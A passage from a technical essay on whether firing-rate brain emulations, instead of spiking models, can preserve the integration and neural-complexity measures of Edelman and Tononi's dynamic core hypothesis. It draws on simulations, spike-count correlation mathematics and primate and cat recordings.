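The formulas based on actual probabilities find the clusters easily. The whole system has 16 equally likely states and therefore 4 bits of entropy, compared with 6 bits for six independent units. The values for three subsets are:

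| Subset | Integration (bits) | Mutual information with the rest (bits) | Cluster index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Units 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Gaussian shortcut would give every subset an integration of zero, since every correlation is zero. Tononi and colleagues report that standard clustering methods also failed on this system.

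The approximate formula gives the XOR system a neural complexity of 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for six coins that always land the same way up and zero for six independent coins. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* connects neural complexity to "synergy", which is dependence that exists in a whole but in none of its parts. Each XOR cluster has only this kind of dependence.

However, the 4 bits are the sum of 2 bits from each of two independent clusters. A high complexity can therefore come from several independent systems, as with the varied recordings that Sarasso and colleagues warn about. It makes sense to look for a cluster boundary first and then compute the complexity inside it, as Tononi and colleagues suggest.

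None of this really favours spikes over firing rates. "On" could mean that a group has a high firing rate, and "off" a low one. A rate model can implement XOR if its units respond nonlinearly to their inputs, and the full formulas would then detect the clusters from the rates alone. The example does count against using only correlations.

It is difficult to get enough data to do anything else. Even if each of the 25 voxels could only be high or low, there would be 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible patterns, and each group had 40 scans. Recording faster helps, but ten minutes of data at 1 ms resolution is still only 600,000 samples. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* did estimate probabilities by counting how often each joint spike pattern occurred, but had to correct for limited sampling. *Analysis of Power Laws, Shape Collapses, and Neural Complexity* describes such a correction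 and notes that continuous variables need separate treatment. Firing rates are usually continuous, so counting their states requires dividing them into levels first.

### Networks that need noise

Edelman and Tononi's group also computed the measures in model networks, where they knew all the connections. *A measure for brain complexity* simulated cortical areas and found that neural complexity was high when the wiring resembled that of real cortex. Features associated with high complexity included dense connections, strong local wiring that organized cells into neuronal groups, patchy connections among the groups, and many two-way connections.

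In 2000, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates from a population and varies them. Shanahan (2008) recounts in *On the Dynamical Complexity of Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons* that they started with randomly connected networks and selected for complexity. The networks evolved towards "small-world" wiring, in which most connections are local but a few shortcuts keep every unit within a few steps of every other.

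The kind of unit used in these networks matters for a firing-rate emulation. *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (Barnett, Buckley and Bullock, 2010) sets out the model behind this work. Each of the model's units, called "neural components", has an activation, a single number that varies continuously. The model has no spikes, but the activations can't be literal firing rates either, because they vary around zero and are negative half the time. They are most naturally read as the amount by which a component's activity is above or below its usual level. The same equation applies whether a component is one cell, a neuronal group or a whole cortical area.

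The original model was a linear process in discrete time, with fresh Gaussian noise at each step. Barnett and colleagues report an error in how Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had calculated its covariances. They also considered discrete steps too unrealistic, and they replaced the model with a version in continuous time:

d*x*ᵢ = (−*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ) d*t* + noise

As before, *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*. This is Lundervold's firing-rate equation with the decay rate α set to 1. Barnett and colleagues compare it to a continuous-time recurrent neural network, a standard model whose units have activity levels instead of spikes.

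For this model, they could work out how neural complexity depends on the wiring. When connections are weak, it is approximately:

*C*ₙ ≈ ((*n* + 1)/48) Σ (*W*ᵢⱼ² + *W*ᵢⱼ*W*ⱼᵢ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

The second term in the brackets is larger when connections run both ways. Two excitatory connections, each of strength *w*, add 2*w*² to the sum if they join different pairs of units, and 4*w*² if they join the same pair in both directions. The two-way arrangement that reentry requires therefore doubles their contribution, even though the model has no spikes, and so no spike timing. At the next level of approximation, loops of three units contribute too. Researchers still use neural complexity to study how connections are arranged. For example, *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* uses it to study why brain regions might have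 evolved to connect mostly to nearby regions.

The noise in the equation is essential. Without it, every *x*ᵢ decays to zero and stays there, as long as the connections are too weak to make activity grow without limit. A firing-rate emulation with no noise and constant input can also settle, with each group firing at a fixed rate. Once activity settles, nothing varies, so the covariances are zero and the correlations are undefined, because computing them means dividing zero by zero.

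An emulation without noise can still be integrated, since its connections remain and raising one group's rate directly would still change the others. In the linear model, noise a millionth as strong gives exactly the same integration, because it shrinks all the variances and covariances by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged. The formula fails only at zero noise, where the variances and covariances are all zero and the correlations are undefined.

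An emulator can avoid this problem by adding noise, giving the model changing input, or using a nonlinear model that keeps fluctuating on its own. In a brain, some of the fluctuation comes from the irregular timing of spikes, which the emulation leaves out. The modeller therefore has to choose what kind of noise to add, and the choice affects the result. Barnett and colleagues give each unit independent noise. If two unconnected groups instead receive noise with a correlation of 0.5, their integration is 0.144 nats even though neither affects the other. Tononi and colleagues say that integration measures interaction only if the system is isolated or the correlated input from outside stays constant.

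### Signals that arrive later

Neural complexity compares the activity of different parts of a system at the same moment. Signals take time to travel, so the measure can miss interactions that are obvious a few milliseconds later.

In an extreme case of the linear model, group A excites group B, and B inhibits A equally strongly. When A's activity rises, B's follows and pushes A's back down. At any given moment, high activity in B is as likely to occur with low activity in A as with high activity in A, so the correlation between them is exactly zero, and so are the integration and the neural complexity. But if activity decays over 10 ms and the connections have a strength of 1, A's activity has a correlation of 0.32 with B's activity 8 ms later.

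Shanahan ran into this limitation in a much more realistic network of 1,000 spiking neurons, 800 of them excitatory, with conduction delays of 1–20 ms. In one version, the excitatory neurons formed eight clusters of 100. Shanahan rewired a varying proportion of the connections to run between clusters, started the network with a single spike, and simulated one minute of its activity.

Shanahan calculated each cluster's average firing rate in a moving 50 ms window, sampled every 20 ms, then used the changes between successive samples to compute two measures. One was the approximate version of neural complexity. The other was causal density, the proportion of possible influences between clusters that are statistically significant. An influence from A to B counts if A's past helps to predict B beyond what B's own past and the other clusters already predict. For these predictions, Shanahan used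 the previous ten samples, or 200 ms.

Causal density peaked at around 0.38 when about 5% of the connections ran between clusters. Neural complexity was low in those networks. It rose only when more connections ran between clusters and the clusters began to synchronize, and by then causal density was already falling. Shanahan argues that the integration was "smeared over time", so a measure restricted to one moment couldn't detect it.

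This result is awkward for the dynamic core hypothesis. According to the theory, integration takes hundreds of milliseconds, but its measure of complexity doesn't relate events at different times. Including each group's recent past in the calculation could correct this, but it would require estimating many more variables.

But using firing rates doesn't cause the limitation, since Shanahan computed causal density from the same rates and found the missing interactions. Shanahan had the exact time of every spike but averaged the spikes into rates because directly analyzing 800 neurons over 59,000 milliseconds wasn't feasible. The core's measures can therefore be computed without spikes, and in a large network, analyzing spikes directly can be impractical. A firing-rate emulation provides everything the formulas need, as long as its rates fluctuate and it runs for long enough.

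## Counting the same spikes in short and long windows

Shanahan had the time of every spike in the simulated network but kept only averages over 50 ms. This kind of averaging removes different amounts of dependence depending on what made the neurons correlated. Two pairs of neurons can look equally synchronized in 5 ms windows, but in 100 ms windows one pair can keep all of its correlation while the other loses nearly all of it.

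### From coincident spikes to correlated counts

Suppose someone records neurons A and B for a long time. Their cross-covariance function, *C*(τ), gives the rate at which B fires at a time τ after A, minus the rate expected by chance. Negative values of τ mean that B fires first. A standard formula, which Barreiro and Ly (2016) set out in *When do Correlations Increase with Firing Rates?*, converts this function into the covariance of the two spike counts in a window of length *T*:

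Cov(*n*_A, *n*_B) = ∫ *C*(τ) (*T* − |τ|) dτ, for τ from −*T* to *T*

The factor (*T* − |τ|) reflects how easily a window can contain both spikes. Two spikes 30 ms apart both land in a 100 ms window only if the first arrives during the window's first 70 ms. Two spikes more than 100 ms apart never land in the same window.

When all the lags that matter are much shorter than the window, the factor is close to *T* throughout, and the formula becomes:

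Cov(*n*_A, *n*_B) ≈ *T* × (area under *C*)

In a long window, therefore, only the total area of the peak matters. Peaks 1 ms and 10 ms wide produce the same covariance if their areas are equal. In a window much shorter than the peak, only the height of *C* at zero lag matters, and the covariance is roughly *T*² × *C*(0).

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. It can rise, fall or stay constant as the window grows.

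### Three pairs of neurons

In this example, there are three pairs of neurons, and every neuron averages 20 spikes per second. Unless something changes its rate, each is a Poisson neuron, with the same small chance of firing in every millisecond regardless of when it last fired. The variance of a Poisson neuron's spike count equals the mean, so the count in a 100 ms window has a mean and variance of 2.

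In the first pair, a common source triggers two spikes per second in both neurons at the same instant. Each neuron fires its other 18 spikes per second independently. The area under *C* is 2 per second, so in a 100 ms window the covariance is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The variance is 2, which gives a correlation of 0.1. In a one-second window, the covariance is 2 and the variance is 20, so the correlation is again 0.1. Millisecond coordination is therefore detectable even in a coarse rate. Coarse windows can also detect correlations that fine ones miss. If B's shared spikes always came 5 ms after A's, the correlation would be zero in 1 ms windows but 0.095 in 100 ms windows.

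The second pair has the same coincidences, but each neuron is less likely than usual to fire 5–15 ms before or after the other. The central peak of *C* has an area of 2 and the trough on each side has an area of −1, so the total is zero. A small covariance of 0.02 remains in long windows because the factor (*T* − |τ|) gives the troughs slightly less weight than the peak. The correlation falls from 0.1 in a 5 ms window to 0.01 in a 100 ms window.

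Real neurons may behave somewhat like this second pair. Barreiro, Thilo and Shea-Brown (2011), in *The A-current and Type I / Type II transition determine collective spiking*, simulated pairs of neurons that received partly the same fluctuating current. They varied one potassium current, which controls how a neuron begins to fire as its input grows. "Type I" neurons, such as cortical pyramidal cells, can start firing at an arbitrarily low rate, while "Type II" neurons, such as cortical fast-spiking inhibitory cells, start abruptly at a higher one. The Type II pairs were more correlated than the Type I pairs in short windows but less correlated in long ones, because negative correlations at longer lags offset the Type II pairs' extra coincident spikes. A modeller who used windowed rates would therefore underestimate the coupling of some kinds of cell more than others.

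The third pair shares no spikes. Once a second, both neurons switch together to a rate of either 16 or 24 spikes per second, chosen at random, and they fire independently at that rate until the next switch. In a 5 ms window, the expected count is only 0.02 spikes above or below its average, so the correlation is 0.004. Over a full second, the expected count is four spikes above or below its average, and the correlation is 0.44. *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations* (2007) describes the general rule that counts become independent in windows much shorter than the duration of the correlation.

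| Window | Shared spikes | Peak with troughs | Shared changes in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 100 ms | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1 second | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.44 |

A correlation of just under 0.1 in 100 ms windows could thus come from exact synchrony or from a slow drift in rate without synchrony. Measuring the correlation at several window lengths can distinguish the two causes.

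Correlations over short and long timescales can also change in opposite directions. In *The Spatial Structure of Stimuli Shapes the Timescale of Correlations*, Litwin-Kumar, Chacron and Doiron (2012) found that when a stimulus covered a larger area, pairs of sensory cells in weakly electric fish became more correlated over short timescales and less correlated over long ones. Someone who measured only slow changes in firing rate would conclude that the larger stimulus had made the cells more independent.

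Even the first pair keeps only about 2% of its mutual information when its spikes are counted in 100 ms windows, although its correlation stays at 0.1. By the Gaussian formula, two counts with a correlation of 0.1 have an integration of 0.005 nats. In a 1 ms window, the two neurons fire together with a probability of about 0.0023, compared with 0.0004 by chance, and their integration is 0.0024 nats. Over the hundred 1 ms windows in 100 ms, this adds up to 0.24 nats, nearly 50 times the figure for the single long window.

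### Redrawing the spikes

The 100 ms counts of the first pair are correlated even though both neurons' mean rates stay at 20 spikes per second. Each count is the number of spikes that actually occurred, so both counts go up whenever a window happens to contain an extra shared spike.

A modeller who keeps only those mean rates can draw new spikes for each neuron independently, at 20 spikes per second. Each neuron's new spike train, viewed alone, looks just like its old one. But the first pair's correlation is now zero in windows of every length, including the 100 ms windows where it was 0.1. The second pair's small remaining correlation disappears too.

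If the modeller redraws the third pair's spikes from the rate at each moment, either 16 or 24, all the correlations in the table's last column remain, because the shared changes in rate produced them. They disappear if the modeller uses the long-run average of 20 instead.

Another method keeps each neuron's actual spike count in every 100 ms window but scatters the spikes at random within the window. For the first pair, this leaves the 100 ms correlation at exactly 0.1 but lowers the 5 ms correlation from 0.1 to 0.005.

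These procedures all "keep only firing rates", but they remove very different amounts of dependence. For an emulation, it matters whether a rate measures how many spikes occurred or how likely spikes are. Most rate models use likelihoods, so they need another source for the first pair's correlation, such as noise that affects both neurons. The model could also include whatever made the two neurons fire together. If a third neuron triggered the shared spikes, a fluctuating variable for that neuron, connected to both A and B, could restore some of the correlation.

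Mean rates can be a useful guide to the missing correlations in one network and of almost no use in another with the same kinds of neuron. Barreiro and Ly simulated networks of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory spiking neurons, whose firing thresholds varied so that some fired much faster than others. In a network with strong excitation, pairs with higher rates were more correlated, and rates explained 41% of the variation in correlation among excitatory pairs in 5 ms windows and 34% in 100 ms windows. With weaker excitation, rates explained less than 0.5%.

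### A thousand neurons at once

So far each variable has described one neuron, which is the hardest case for firing rates. The elements in the theory are usually groups of neurons, and weak correlations between neurons add up in a group's total activity.

If *N* neurons each have a spike count with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total count is:

Var(total) = *N*σ² (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

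For 1,000 neurons with ρ = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the variance of the total is about 11 times what it would be if the neurons were independent. If each neuron fires 20 spikes per second, the group produces an average of 100 spikes in a 5 ms window. The total typically differs from that average by about 33 spikes, compared with about 10 if the neurons were independent.

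Anyone who recorded a single pair of neurons would probably miss a correlation of 0.01, because distinguishing it from zero takes around 40,000 windows, or more than an hour of recording with 100 ms windows. In the whole group, the same correlation more than triples the typical fluctuation.

The effect on the dependence between groups is larger still. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 neurons, and every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.01, whether or not they are in the same group. The correlation between the groups' totals is 10/10.99, or 0.91. By the Gaussian formula, the integration is 0.00005 nats between two neurons and 0.88 nats between the two groups. If neurons in different groups had a correlation of only 0.001, the totals would still have a correlation of 0.09.

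A firing-rate emulation with one variable per group can therefore represent weak synchrony very well if its time step is short enough and the group's rate can fluctuate as a whole. A builder can easily miss the second condition by assuming that a large group's rate must be smooth because its neurons' randomness averages out. The emulation then loses most of the dependence between neurons and has the variance of independent ones.

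*Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals* (Mazurek and Shadlen, 2002) showed how badly that assumption can fail. It simulated groups of neurons firing at a constant average of 50 spikes per second. Independent neurons gave a nearly steady group rate, and adding more made it steadier. When the average correlation between pairs was 0.2, mostly from spikes within a few milliseconds of each other, the group's rate fluctuated widely, sometimes exceeding 150 spikes per second. Going from 100 neurons to 500 hardly reduced the fluctuations because, by the formula, the variability of the average falls by less than 2% when ρ = 0.2.

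Mazurek and Shadlen treat these jumps as noise because they obscure the signal the group is supposed to carry. A group of 100 independent neurons could represent a brief oscillation in rate at up to 576 Hz, but with a correlation of 0.2, the limit was about 50 Hz. The measures of the dynamic core count the same jumps as dependence, which raises integration. A brain with more synchronous groups could therefore have higher integration but be worse at transmitting rapid changes in rate.

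In *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, Shadlen and Newsome (1998) give one argument for modelling groups of neurons by their firing rates. A cortical neuron receives 3,000–10,000 synaptic contacts, and it would fire constantly if inhibition didn't balance excitation. In their model, this balance made the output spikes so irregular that nobody could recover the timing pattern of the inputs from them. They inferred that cortical neurons are unlikely to send information in patterns of spikes, and proposed that groups of 50–100 neurons represent quantities by their average rate. A hundred neurons gave a reliable estimate within 10–50 ms, the length of a single interval between one neuron's spikes.

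If they are right, an emulation that uses group firing rates and time steps of about 10 ms would keep most of the information that cortical neurons pass to one another. But their argument is mainly about what a neuron can extract from its inputs, while the core's measures count any dependence, whether or not another neuron uses it.

### What a 50 ms average kept

Shanahan's simulation used group rates of this kind, but with a much longer window. A moving average of length *T* multiplies the amplitude of a rhythm of frequency *f* by sin(π*fT*)/(π*fT*). With a 50 ms window, a 4 Hz rhythm keeps 94% of its amplitude. A 40 Hz rhythm disappears because the window spans exactly two cycles, so the peaks and troughs cancel.

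In this network, the neurons in each cluster excited one another so strongly that they tended to fire in a burst and then fall silent together while they recovered. Each cluster's activity rose and fell about four times per second, and averaging spikes over the window preserved that rhythm almost perfectly. The peak causal density of 0.38 means that roughly 21 of the 56 possible influences among the eight clusters were statistically significant.

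Shanahan also measured how consistently the clusters' slow rhythms kept the same phase relationship. This synchrony rose steadily with the number of connections between clusters, which helps to explain the fall in causal density. Each cluster's activity became so predictable from the others that no single cluster added much to a prediction based on the rest. With too many connections, all the clusters sometimes fell silent at once, and nothing was left to restart them. Only 265 of the 500 networks with eight clusters stayed active for the whole run. A further 500 networks with ten clusters showed the same decline in causal density.

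The synchrony here is between waves that last a quarter of a second. Shanahan's results show that there can be a lot of dependence among groups in rates averaged over 50 ms, and that locking the groups together reduces it. The averaging would have hidden any coordination at 40 Hz, and Shanahan didn't repeat the analysis with shorter windows, so we can't tell how much dependence was lost.

### Local synchrony and distant drift

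Experimenters have separated the two kinds of dependence in real brains. In one study, they implanted grids of 100 electrodes in the primary visual cortex of five anaesthetized macaques, showed the animals drifting stripes for 1.28 seconds at a time, and recorded 4,488 pairs of neurons.

To isolate synchrony, the experimenters divided each trial into 50 ms bins and replaced every spike with one drawn at random from the same bin on any trial. This shuffling kept the slower changes in rate but not the precise coordination between neurons. They then subtracted the cross-correlation that remained from the original, which left only the coordination faster than about 50 ms.

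Spike counts over a full trial had an average correlation of 0.18, which declined slowly with distance and was still 0.06 for neurons 5–10 mm apart. Synchrony declined over much shorter distances. About 13% of pairs less than 0.75 mm apart had a significant peak within 10 ms of zero lag, compared with 0.75% of pairs more than 2 mm apart. Beyond 3 mm, the average peak was undetectable.

These results are encouraging for firing-rate emulations. Most of the precise coordination was between close neighbours. An emulation might place these in the same group, and a fast population rate would then capture much of their coordination. Between distant neurons, the dependence was slow enough for windowed rates to capture. The correlation grew with the length of the window until about 200–300 ms and then levelled off, so a window about as long as a core is supposed to last would include nearly all of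 the correlation.

Caution is warranted because an average over pairs can miss synchrony that is too weak to detect between two neurons but substantial between two groups of 1,000. The monkeys were also anaesthetized, so on Edelman and Tononi's theory their brains probably had no dynamic core during the recordings.

Results from awake monkeys are somewhat different. Experimenters recorded pairs of neighbouring neurons in area MT, which processes motion, while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. Most of the correlation between the neurons' spike counts over two seconds came from narrow peaks in the cross-correlation, on a scale of 10–100 ms. These neurons resembled the first pair in the table more than the third, although their spikes weren't coordinated to within a few milliseconds.

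Smith and Sommer (2013) compared the primary visual cortex with V4, a later visual area, in *Spatial and temporal scales of neuronal correlation in visual area V4*. In both areas, neurons were about twice as correlated when the monkey looked at a blank screen as when it saw a stimulus. So a higher correlation between neurons evidently doesn't mean that the animal is seeing more.

Correlations also differ a lot in size between experiments, partly because the experiments use different windows. *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* reports on 22,705 pairs of neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. The average correlation was only 0.03 in 100 ms windows, and it changed considerably with window length. By the group formula, even a correlation of 0.03 would make the variance of the total activity of 1,000 neurons 31 times as large as if they were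 independent.

Dividing dependence into fast synchrony and slow drift is a simplification. In *Timescales of Multineuronal Activity Patterns Reflect Temporal Structure of Visual Stimuli*, Jurjuţ, Nikolić and colleagues (2011) examined cat visual cortex at every scale from synchronous spikes to mean rates and found coexisting patterns on a continuum of timescales. A modeller who adds a fast synchrony variable to a slow rate variable could still miss patterns at the timescales in between.

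### Which kind of dependence goes with seeing an object

These recordings show how far each kind of dependence extends, but not what either contributes to perception. Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse (2004) tested this in *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex*, using monkeys that had to group pieces of contour into objects. One influential theory held that neurons mark features as belonging together by synchronizing their spikes to within milliseconds. If so, neurons responding to the same contour should have fired more synchronously than neurons responding to different contours.

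Synchrony between the neurons was unrelated to how the contours were grouped. But their firing rates varied together from trial to trial, most strongly when the neurons were responding to features of the same object. Fluctuations in the monkey's attention caused most of this shared variation.

This is about as much support as a single experiment could give to the idea that a core can be built from firing rates, because the dependence that matched the object's unity was in the rates. However, attention may have driven both neurons from outside. The shared variation was also across trials, so it doesn't show whether the neurons became integrated within the few hundred milliseconds that the theory allows.

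Wolf Singer, whose laboratory did much of the early work on synchrony, reads the evidence differently. In *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, Singer (2021) describes experiments in which two overlapping contours moved in different directions. The responding neurons split into two sets, with synchronous firing within each set and no millisecond-scale correlation between them. All the neurons raised their firing rates by the same amount, so the rates alone didn't show which neurons belonged together.

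Singer also answers the objection that neurons in the primary visual cortex don't all synchronize when they respond to the same object. These neurons represent only very simple features, and Singer expects synchrony to bind whole objects at later stages of the visual system. This is a reasonable reply to a test that uses complicated objects, but it is less convincing against Roelfsema and colleagues. Singer still assigns basic perceptual grouping to the primary visual cortex, and joining contours seems to be an example of it.

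Singer claims more broadly that rate and synchrony can vary independently and carry different information. When monkeys saw a large surface of a single colour, neurons in the primary visual cortex synchronized strongly while their rates rose only moderately. When the patch that a neuron responded to had a different colour from its surroundings, its rate rose sharply and it stopped firing in synchrony with the neurons responding to the background. Using firing rate to judge how strongly the neurons interact would therefore rank these two cases in the wrong order.

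There is also causal evidence that two-way connections produce synchrony. In an experiment Singer describes, cutting the fibres between the hemispheres disrupted synchrony between neurons on opposite sides of the brain. Before the cut, those neurons had fired together with no average delay, even though signals take time to cross. The result shows that reentry can coordinate spikes over long distances, whereas synchrony in the macaque recordings extended only a short distance. It doesn't show that synchrony was what mattered, because the fibres carry every kind of signal between the hemispheres.

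An emulation might keep the two contours separate if it gave each set of neurons its own fast population rate. Each set's volleys would appear as peaks in its rate, and the two rates would peak at different times. But neurons from the two sets can be neighbours. An emulation with one rate for each patch of cortex would combine their spikes, and the total would not show which set produced which peak. The builder could avoid this by grouping neurons by the contour they prefer, but would have to choose the groups before running the emulation. In Singer's account, the same neurons synchronize when they respond to one contour and split into separate sets when they respond to two, so no fixed grouping would be right for every scene.

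## Jittering spikes in a simulated thalamocortical system

Singer's recordings show that synchrony and firing rate can vary separately, but not what would have happened if the same spikes had arrived a few milliseconds earlier or later. Researchers can test this in a simulation by shifting the spikes, as Edelman and Tononi did with Erik Lumer in 1997, a year before they published the dynamic core hypothesis. It is Edelman and Tononi's most direct test of whether spike timing matters to the interactions that are supposed to form a core.

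### The model and its rhythms

Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) describe the simulation in the first of two papers titled *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*. Its 65,000 spiking neurons represent parts of a primary and a secondary visual area, the matching regions of the thalamus, and the reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus. The connections form loops of several sizes. Some stay within a small patch of cortex, some link the two visual areas in both directions, and some run from the cortex to the thalamus and back.

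When the model received visual input, its neurons sporadically began to fire in synchronous rhythms of 20–60 Hz, similar to those in real brains. Nobody had programmed a rhythm into it. Loops within the cortex could sustain the rhythms on their own, and loops through the thalamus amplified them.

In *How well do reduced models capture the dynamics in models of interacting neurons?*, Li, Chariker and Young (2017) briefly explain how such rhythms arise. Excitatory neurons excite one another, so once a few fire, more follow. They also excite inhibitory neurons, but inhibition takes effect a few milliseconds later than excitation, so part of the population fires before inhibition stops the rest. When the inhibition wears off, the cycle can start again.

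In the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi says that formulating the dynamic core hypothesis required large-scale computer models, among other things. This lends some support to the suspicion that the theory tacitly assumes spikes, although Edelman and Tononi developed neural complexity partly using linear models without spikes.

### Moving spikes by a few milliseconds

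The second paper reports the jitter test. In outline, it works like this:

1. Run the model with a visual stimulus and measure the neurons' firing rates and their selectivity, which is how much more strongly they respond to some stimuli than to others.
2. Displace the spikes by small random amounts, so that spikes that would have coincided no longer do. Leave the connections and the neurons' own properties alone.
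3. Let the displaced spikes act on the neurons that receive them, and see whether rates and selectivity change.

Displacing spikes doesn't add or remove any, so if the rates change, the receiving neurons must be responding differently to the same number of spikes. This makes the test more informative than scattering the spikes in a finished recording, which changes the statistics but can't affect any neuron.

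Lumer and colleagues found that synchrony within 4 ms significantly affected the rates and selectivity of the responses. The effect was clearest in the loops that matter most for reentry, those between cortical areas and between the cortex and the thalamus.

This may seem surprising, because the model's neurons had membrane time constants of 8–16 ms. The time constant is the time an input's effect on a neuron's voltage takes to decay to 37% of its original size. A 4 ms difference in input timing might be expected not to affect a neuron that adds up inputs over 8 ms or more.

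But a neuron fires only if its voltage crosses a threshold, so a small loss can keep it from firing. Suppose that a neuron's voltage must rise by 10 millivolts (mV) for it to fire, and that 20 spikes arrive, each raising the voltage by 0.6 mV. If they arrive together, the voltage rises by 12 mV and the neuron fires. If they arrive evenly over 4 ms, the effect of the early ones has partly decayed by the time the last one arrives. With a time constant of 8 ms, the rise then peaks at 9.5 mV and the neuron does not fire, but with a time constant of 16 ms, it reaches 10.6 mV and the neuron still fires.

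A loop can compound this loss. If jitter weakened a signal by 10% each time it passed between two groups, about 35% of it would remain after five round trips. This is one plausible reason the effect was clearest in loops, though the real model is much more complicated.

The example also suggests that timing shouldn't matter when a neuron is already close enough to its threshold. If this neuron were 3 mV closer, it would fire in all of these cases. Similarly, in simulations of layered networks of spiking neurons, synchrony in the first layer could greatly amplify the signal in later layers when the average input kept neurons well below threshold. When the average input kept them close to threshold, synchrony had no effect on how the signal travelled, and simple units with a linear response could replace the spiking neurons. So timing may matter in one state of a brain but not in another, even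 if the wiring is the same.

A statistically significant effect isn't necessarily large. An emulator could probably tolerate firing rates that were off by 2%, but not by 50%.

The test's result is also ambiguous, because jittering individual spikes both scatters coincidences between particular neurons and flattens the peaks in the group's instantaneous population rate. Random shifts with a standard deviation of 4 ms would reduce a 20 Hz rhythm in that rate to 88% of its original size, a 40 Hz rhythm to 60%, and a 60 Hz rhythm to 32%. A firing-rate emulation that followed the population rate in steps of a millisecond or two would reflect this change. The jitter test is therefore strong evidence against relying on windowed rates, but much weaker evidence that an emulation needs individual spikes.

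Someone could separate the two by swapping spikes between neurons in the same group, which would keep the population rate identical in every millisecond but change which neurons fire together. If that also altered the responses elsewhere, even a population rate measured every millisecond would be too coarse to account for them.

Work on real thalamic cells illustrates the ambiguity. In *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony in the Emergence of Cortical Feature Selectivity*, Kelly and colleagues (2014) recorded how cells in the visual thalamus of anaesthetized cats responded to drifting gratings. They combined the responses into artificial populations, varied the spread of spike times from 6 to 40 ms, and fed the spikes to a simulated cortical neuron. Synchrony contributed directly to the neuron's selectivity for the grating's orientation, much as it had to selectivity in Lumer's model.

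But the simulated neuron pooled all its input spikes into a single train and weighted them equally. Its response therefore depended only on how many spikes arrived at each moment, not on which thalamic cells they came from. A fast population rate would contain nearly everything that affected its response.

It is difficult to test the effect of spike timing alone in a living brain. Researchers have used light to hyperpolarize the thalamus of anaesthetized rats, which makes its cells less ready to fire, while recording from both the thalamus and the cortex. The thalamus can switch between steady firing and bursts, which affects the timing of its spikes. But this kind of manipulation can also change how many spikes the cells fire, so if the cortex responds differently, timing may not be the reason.

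### Clusters that collapse at a threshold

The jitter test measured rates and selectivity but not integration or the cluster index, so it doesn't directly show that timing changes which groups belong to a core. A later claim about the same simulations comes closer to showing this.

Tononi and colleagues wrote in 1998 that reentry in these simulations could temporarily bind neuronal groups into a cluster that stood out sharply from the neurons around it, even though no gap in the wiring separated them. The clusters arose through a phase transition, an abrupt change in the behaviour of the whole system, like water freezing. A cluster collapsed below a well-defined threshold.

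They attribute the formation of clusters partly to voltage-dependent connections, which transmit more strongly when the receiving neuron is already active. Activity strengthens these connections, which then produce more activity. They therefore think that weakening the connections could make a cluster collapse, just as slower conduction could.

A threshold of this kind doesn't require spikes. Two groups that excite each other can have one in a very simple rate model:

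d*x*_A/d*t* = −*x*_A + tanh(*w* *x*_B)

d*x*_B/d*t* = −*x*_B + tanh(*w* *x*_A)

Here *x* is how far a group's activity is above its resting level, *w* is the strength of the connections, and tanh is a curve that levels off, so activity can't grow without limit. Any activity dies away if *w* is below 1, but if *w* is above 1, a small initial increase is enough for the groups to keep each other active indefinitely. At *w* = 1.1, both groups settle at about half of their maximum activity.

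However, small errors matter more near a threshold. Suppose synchrony in the brain accounts for 10% of the connections' strength and a modeller leaves it out. A strength of 1.1 then falls to 0.99, below the threshold, and the groups can no longer sustain each other. Far from the threshold, the same mistake would only make their activity somewhat too low.

Other simulations have also produced sudden transitions. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, a simplified network of thalamocortical columns had two main states. It either produced spontaneous gamma rhythms or suddenly "ignited" into one of many possible coherent patterns. That network comes from the global workspace tradition, so abrupt transitions don't specifically favour the dynamic core, but they make it more believable that Lumer's threshold wasn't a quirk of one model.

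### From spike timing to the core

These results support a fairly strong argument that a core needs spike timing:

1. A core consists of the groups that reentry binds together at a particular time.
2. How strongly a group responds to reentrant signals depends on whether their spikes arrive within a few milliseconds of one another.
3. A model without spike timing will therefore make some groups respond too strongly and others too weakly.
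4. Such a model will bind together different groups, or perhaps none, and so it will have a different core or no core.

Spike timing matters to the argument because of what it causes. The argument doesn't assume that synchrony is itself conscious or that it appears in the theory's definitions. It is therefore hard to dismiss the argument by pointing out that integration can be computed from any variable, because computing integration correctly doesn't help if the model's interactions are wrong.

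The jitter test supports the second step, and the threshold makes the fourth more plausible, since a modest error in the interactions might dissolve a cluster. The third step is the weak point. Lumer and colleagues detected the effect of synchrony as a change in firing rates and in selectivity, which is a pattern of firing rates. A rate model doesn't need to include the cause of a change in rate if it predicts the change correctly.

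Every rate model already accounts for some of the details it leaves out. Ion channels, for instance, affect how strongly neurons respond to input. A rate model doesn't simulate them, but the modeller includes their effect in the gain, a number or curve that converts a group's input into its output. The modeller could include the effect of synchrony in the gain as well.

### When a gain can replace synchrony

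Suppose that group A excites group B, and that B's rate depends on both A's rate, *r*_A, and A's synchrony, *s*:

*r*_B = 0.5 *r*_A (1 + 2*s*)

If A's synchrony always rises with its rate, so that *s* = *r*_A/200, the modeller can substitute this into the equation and get:

*r*_B = 0.5 *r*_A (1 + *r*_A/100)

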